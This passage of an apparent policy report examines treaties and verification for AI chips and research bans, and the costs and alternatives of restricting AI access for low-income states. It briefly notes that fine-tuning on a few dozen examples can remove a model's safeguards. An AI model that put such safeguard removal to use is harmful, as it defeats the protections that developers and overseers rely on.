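Whether China joins matters more than any clause about inspections. Belfield thinks the agency he proposes would more likely consist of US allies, without China. Chinese companies could then supply countries that failed the agency's tests, if the Chinese government let them. MIRI's design would prevent this by putting China on the governing council, but it requires the US and China to agree first.

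A government that disliked American conditions might also join China's World AI Cooperation Organization for its easier export terms, depending on what Beijing asked in return. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh prefer a system centred on the United Nations. They argue that technology controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them.

There have been a few proposals to pay poorer countries' costs. Belfield describes French recommendations for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. Neither required recipients to accept inspections, so the aid would make a country richer without giving it an extra reason to join an agreement.

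### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The comparison with nuclear material works fairly well for new chips because they are expensive, hard to make and possible to count. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in chip production depend on a single company. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals, and inspectors could use similar equipment in data centres. For chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie suggest an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

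Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The sixteen chips that can run Kimi K3 would therefore be hard to find, particularly in a country where police and tax inspectors rarely visit business premises.

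Nuclear-style controls are less suited to model weights, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a model, whereas the police may be able to recover a stolen kilogram of enriched uranium. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing power than MIRI's treaty would allow, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty couldn't stop people from using those models. It would ban further training only above 10²³ calculations. Training on a few dozen examples can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and that takes far less computation than the limit.

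The dangerous quantity is also much less stable for AI chips than for uranium. The IAEA puts the amount needed for a bomb at approximately 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and physics keeps that figure from changing much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years to give the same protection, and inspectors would soon have to look for single machines.

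When politicians and companies called for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, critics made a related objection, that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes huge buildings and as much electricity as a city. He is right about training, but the critics have the better argument about finished models. A weak state's government, or a criminal group on its territory, is far more likely to misuse a finished model than to train a new one.

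The IAEA's small quantities protocol would be worth copying for limited-capacity states. It suspends most of the agency's routine requirements for countries with little or no nuclear material. An AI agency could similarly let a country with a few hundred chips file a short declaration and accept an occasional visit, without building a full frontier regulator. The country could then afford to join, and could take on more duties if it built larger data centres.

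### Can anyone verify limits on research?

MIRI's treaty would also ban some AI research, because a chip limit would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for governments to check that others are obeying such a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, undercover operations and software that scans a company's code for forbidden work. Some of these methods are not ready to use.

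The hardest research to detect needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of those advances with less computing power than a single server of eight H100 chips provides. He knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

Researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at a large scale, which makes the researchers easier to notice. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could keep in touch with many of them. Scher guesses that a criminal ban might cut total research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. AI systems may also take over much of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

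Few leading AI researchers work in limited-capacity states, but some might move to one if the rest of the world banned their work. A handful of researchers with one server would need only electricity, an internet connection and officials who didn't investigate them. The host government might not know they were there, or might protect them in return for a share of the results.

Several of the methods on the list would work badly in such a country. A whistleblower who reports a secret laboratory needs protection from its backers, but the local police may be working for those backers. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards could also help, as they do in American financial regulation, where whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the authorities collect.

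He also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has agreed to. These could make up for weak or corrupt local courts if the government let the inspectors in. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand short-notice inspections of one another, which the inspected country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

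## What would restriction cost these countries, and what could be done instead?

The harm from restriction depends mostly on what suppliers withhold. A clinic in Malawi loses little if it can't use the best current model, because older and open-weight models can do most of what it needs. It loses much more if no foreign company will serve it at all, or if a service it relies on suddenly stops. Alternatives such as training officials or paying for supervised access are fairly cheap, but donors have rarely measured whether they work.

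Critics object mainly that restriction slows development, leaves defenders worse equipped than attackers, lets one foreign government switch off essential services, and drives buyers to suppliers who set no conditions.

### Slower development and public services

Some experiments in poorer countries have measured what AI can do for public services. In 2024, World Bank researchers tested a six-week after-school course in Nigeria's Edo State, where pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. Pupils offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others, a large gain for such a short course. The other pupils had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

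In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, though the study didn't show that patients recovered better. In another experiment, Kenyan small-business owners got an AI adviser. Businesses that were already doing well tended to gain and struggling ones tended to lose, so the average effect was about zero.

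All three experiments used versions of GPT-4, and anyone can now download a better model, so withholding only the newest models would not take away these benefits. Losing all hosted access would do more harm, because few clinics have the engineers and servers to run a model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski add that firms without advanced models would become less productive than foreign competitors. That is plausible for a country that exports digital services, but no measured effect supports it yet.

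Many of the obstacles have nothing to do with export controls. Agwaibor (2026), in *Africa's AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem*, reports that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. Kenya can buy advanced American chips fairly freely, yet a $1 billion data centre planned there by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 has stalled. President William Ruto said that switching it on would mean cutting off power to half the country. iAfrica's *Africa's Four Biggest Tech Economies Admit Heavy Dependence on US Big Tech* reports that the project stalled because the government would not commit to buying as much computing power as the companies demanded. Both explanations could be true, and looser chip rules would not have solved either problem.

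### Weaker defences

Woodward and Rogoyski use the term "trailing edge" for under-resourced organisations that face AI-assisted attackers but can't use AI defences. They think whole countries can be in the same position if price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision keeps good models from their defenders.

Those defenders could be missing valuable tools. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. But organisations that buy such tools probably also have better staff, so AI may not account for all of the savings.

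Lacking the best model is rarely the weakest states' main problem, however, because the AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses. In 2022, before today's models existed, criminals used ransomware to force Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. If a ministry hasn't installed last year's updates, a better model would mainly reveal more flaws than the ministry can fix. Much routine defence, such as sorting through security logs or deciding which updates to install first, doesn't need a frontier model.

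The objection is stronger for a capable organisation in a weak state. A central bank or mobile phone company with good security staff could use a restricted cyber model immediately, but Anthropic left almost all such organisations out of Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most decision-makers without access also lack the data and contacts to prepare for a crisis. Excluding capable organisations makes sense only if a leak would be worse than leaving them unprepared.

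### Services that a foreign government can switch off

The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a government can end access to a hosted model within hours. A contract may give little protection, as an Indian case shows. Akbaruddin's *Starlink and the digital sovereignty question* describes how Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it in July 2025. Microsoft resumed them after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. In September 2026, the same court ordered the Indian arm of SAP, a German software company, to restore support that it had stopped even though its contract with Nayara was under Indian law.

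Nayara could turn to an independent court, and it operates in a market that foreign companies want to keep. A utility in a small country with weak courts would probably have neither advantage.

The fear of a cutoff can itself be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives. A low-income country can't build its own, so it has to accept the risk or find a second supplier.

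The best reply to this objection is that usage control depends on the power to withdraw a service. If a provider can't cut off a hospital, it can't cut off a secret police unit either. The power can still have limits. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that control frontier models to publish their criteria for restriction and consult other countries in advance. They also want hospitals, utilities and incident responders to keep their access when others lose it. Such promises would help against careless orders like the one in June, but a government that believed it was in danger could break them.

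### Buyers who go elsewhere

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops the fourth objection. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk somewhere less visible, so a rule meant to make AI safer paradoxically leaves regulators knowing less about how people use it. In his account, people start using unapproved tools, countries come to depend more on a few foreign cloud companies, and demand shifts to providers outside Western regulation.

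His evidence for this is indirect. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that some employees get around bans, but it doesn't measure how many obey them. A company whose ban stopped nine people in ten would still count toward the 69 percent. His other main example is the smuggling of advanced chips, which is weak evidence of what a health ministry in a poor country does when a provider refuses to serve it.

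In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 56 percent of the chatbot market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, three countries where the leading American companies offer no service. This fits Gomes's argument. But DeepSeek also had 11 to 14 percent in countries such as Uganda, where people could use ChatGPT, so restriction can't be the only reason for its success. DeepSeek's chatbot is also free, which matters more where incomes are low. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates cover use by the general public, not by governments.

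Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities. He claims only that displacement may cancel out this benefit when there is no supervised alternative.

The strongest argument for restriction is that nobody can undo a release, whereas a supplier that refuses too many customers can relax its rules later. Even a restriction that eventually fails can be valuable, because it can give a few trusted organisations time to use a new hacking ability to find and repair flaws before attackers get something similar.

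This delay helps a limited-capacity state only where the repairs reach its systems. A phone in Kampala may install an update automatically, but a tax office's server can stay vulnerable until an employee updates it. Chatham House expects defences to take years to catch up with AI threats, while open models have trailed closed ones by months. Many systems in these states would therefore still be exposed when the delay ended.

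The reply is most persuasive when a developer is deciding whether to publish weights that would give everyone a dangerous new ability. It is a weak reason to deny a government access to an ordinary hosted model, because the government can already download a comparable one. Refusal would keep the provider from seeing how the government uses the model, without gaining time for anyone.

Gomes would prefer open models to run on chips with built-in checks, but that hardware is still mostly a proposal. He also considers combining restriction with monitored, subsidised cloud access, which donors and companies could offer now. He expects this combination to keep more users where someone can audit them, though people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

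### A layered strategy, and who can afford it

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers combine several protections. They don't think such countries can realistically train frontier models themselves. The table below includes their rough cost estimates where they give them, and the last column applies the strategy to a low-income state.

| Protection | Estimated cost | What a low-income state could do |
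|---|---|---|
| Basic cyber security | No estimate | Start with updates, backups, passwords and monitoring |
| Negotiated guarantees of access | No estimate | Negotiate through a regional group, since it has little influence alone |
| Legal control over data and systems | Modest | Put rights to audit and to change supplier into every contract |
| Models adapted to national languages | Under $10 million each | Share the cost with neighbours or a donor |
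| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Train a few people and share a testing centre |
| Running models on local computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keep a small back-up for the most important work |
| Pooled regional computing | No estimate | Buy a share of a centre |

Some of these sums are very large for a poor government. Liberia's national budget for 2025 was about $880 million, so $50 million for local computing would have taken almost 6 percent of it. A low-income state should put basic security first. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that spending on it almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training models.

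A country can start with a much smaller open-weight backup than the table suggests. Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary external hard disk. Renting the sixteen chips needed to run it would cost about 0.05 percent of Liberia's budget each year at the price assumed earlier, though their foreign owner could end the rental. A smaller model on a server in the capital would be less capable, but it would be harder for outsiders to cut off.

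Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend having two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and regularly practising the switch to the back-up. A ministry with three IT staff may struggle to manage two contracts, but it could still disconnect its main model for a day each year to test the back-up.

### Sharing a regional computing centre

A shared centre would spread the cost of chips, engineers and reliable power over several countries. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the European Union's joint supercomputers and to a supercomputer in India that the United Arab Emirates financed. The technology company Cassava opened an AI data centre in South Africa with Nvidia in March 2026.

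African investors might be able to pay for more data centres. According to Semafor's *The battle to ensure Africa’s digital sovereignty*, the continent needs up to $20 billion of investment in them and holds $4.4 trillion in domestic capital. Cassava's chief executive says financing is the main bottleneck, ahead of technology and demand. Investors will still expect customers to pay their bills, which the poorest governments are least able to promise.

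Sharing also creates new dependence. If a hospital in Malawi used a centre in Johannesburg, a power cut or court order in South Africa could cut off the hospital's service, and the centre would still need American chips. A regional agreement could at least give Malawi a vote on the rules and a right to be notified. The members would also have to agree on what to do if one of their interior ministries used the centre to track journalists, but governments that dislike criticising each other may prefer to leave this out of the agreement.

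### What digital sovereignty can mean

Many governments say they want digital sovereignty, which can mean anything from owning every part of a system to having a choice of suppliers. The most popular policy is data localisation, a requirement to store data inside the country. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* argues that this achieves little if foreign companies still own the cloud systems that process the data. Some North African countries built data centres and then hired outside companies to run them, according to iAfrica. Jani suggests, based on his research in Kenya, that sovereignty policies can sometimes increase dependence.

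In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg (2026), the US Under Secretary of State for economic affairs, rejects a UN idea that every country should have a minimum of its own computers, data and models, with a multibillion-dollar fund to help pay for them. He says that copying what already exists is the surest way to stay a generation behind. That is a good argument against Malawi building a frontier laboratory but a poor one against it keeping a back-up. Helberg's government also has an interest in the question because it promotes sales of American AI packages.

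African Business suggests a more modest aim of using sovereignty as bargaining power. African companies already build legal, medical and financial services on models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek without owning them. Governments could likewise accept foreign technology but negotiate harder over data, standards and ownership. To do so, they need people who understand what they are buying. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, Jili (2026) says that models such as Anthropic's Mythos raise questions of institutional capacity as well as access. A ministry with access to Mythos would still need the authority to make other departments act on the model's findings.

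Chatham House says middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry, face a similar choice. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or other favours in return for access, or coordinate with each other. Chatham House prefers coordination because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It recommends sharing information about threats, preparing teams that can help across borders, and negotiating with AI companies as a group.

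ThinkTankWeekly's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a summary of a longer Chatham House paper, adds the options of specialising in one part of the AI supply chain and hedging by combining several providers. Most limited-capacity states have no AI industry in which to specialise, but they can hedge by using an open model, and some can coordinate with other states. Kenya already belongs to the network of government AI institutes that Chatham House wants to strengthen. A poorer neighbour could gain if Kenya passed on warnings and lent it specialists.

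### Does outside help work?

Outside help can address the weakness that makes restriction seem necessary, but its record is thin and mixed. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported that American agencies had spent about $178 million in 36 countries on equipment to detect smuggled nuclear material. It found that corrupt border officials, poor maintenance and sites without adequate infrastructure threatened to make the equipment less useful. A donor who gives customs officers a scanner for AI servers should expect the same problems.

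Failed training may be harder to notice, because counting the officials who attended a course is much easier than finding out whether they later stopped a shipment or an attack. In 2023, the GAO found that the State Department had not comprehensively evaluated its work to help other countries fight cybercrime. Assistance under Resolution 1540 is similarly hard to judge.

Incentives can partly replace training, as they apparently did in the trading hubs that the United States threatened in 2007 to list as diversion risks. The threat cost American taxpayers very little. But those hubs had valuable trade to protect and enough money to hire inspectors. A poorer state would probably need both the threat and the training.

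Several kinds of help seem worth testing:

- **Export-control offices.** A donor could pay for two or three specialists for several years and connect them to manufacturers' serial-number records. This would suit a trading hub much better than a landlocked country with no data centres.
- **Incident response teams.** The United States promised Costa Rica $25 million after the 2022 attack, partly for a centre to monitor government networks. A small country could start more cheaply with a few people and a neighbour to call at night.
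- **Procurement rules.** Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI?* proposes that governments control who selects their AI systems, who can inspect them and who can change the provider. A model contract is cheap to write, but the ministry still needs someone who will enforce it.
- **Subsidised hosted access.** At an assumed $20 a month each, accounts for 2,000 nurses would cost $480,000 a year. The provider could close a misused account without affecting the others.

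Donors also need to plan for when their funding ends. Zawya's column notes that donor-backed pilot projects often show that an idea works, then stall when governments try to expand them. If the subsidy for the nurses' accounts stopped after two years, the health ministry would have to find the money or return to its old methods. Companies may also gain more than the country does. A researcher quoted by iAfrica said that, through its partnership with Rwanda, Anthropic gets somebody else to absorb the cost of adopting its product. Contracts that let the ministry export its data and test competing models would reduce this problem.

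Aid can come with conditions that weaken the recipient. ProPublica, in a report reproduced on Techdirt's *digital sovereignty* page, found that the United States made health aid to Uganda depend on access to millions of people's health data. Uganda agreed because refusing could have cost it more than a billion dollars in funding for diseases such as HIV and malaria. Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the initial American demands. Countries that urgently need medicine have less bargaining power.

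### When help strengthens an abusive government

The same support can protect citizens or help a government watch them. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about an €11.5 million European Union project to control migration in Niger, which included surveillance drones, cameras, a wiretapping centre and a device for tracking mobile phones. In November 2022, the European Ombudsman found that the European Commission had not done enough to assess the human rights effects of projects under the same fund. Eight months later, Niger's army overthrew the elected president. Any equipment delivered by then presumably came under the new rulers' control, so donors have to consider future governments as well as the present one.

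Some kinds of help are much harder to misuse than others. Software updates, backups and training in how to recover a hospital's records are of almost no use to a secret police force. Tools that search phones or monitor internet traffic are far riskier, though an honest incident response team may need some of them. Donors could place such a team in a university or a telecoms regulator rather than in the interior ministry, and publish what it may collect. This would protect citizens less if the president could order the regulator to hand over the data.

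Donors can also choose recipients within a government. American law already forbids aid to a particular police or army unit when there is credible evidence that it has committed gross human rights abuses. A similar rule for AI could let Uganda's health ministry receive subsidised accounts while the police received none. The agreement would also need to keep the police from getting the ministry's medical records, and let an outside auditor verify this. Those records show where patients live and who their next of kin are, which a unit looking for protesters might want.
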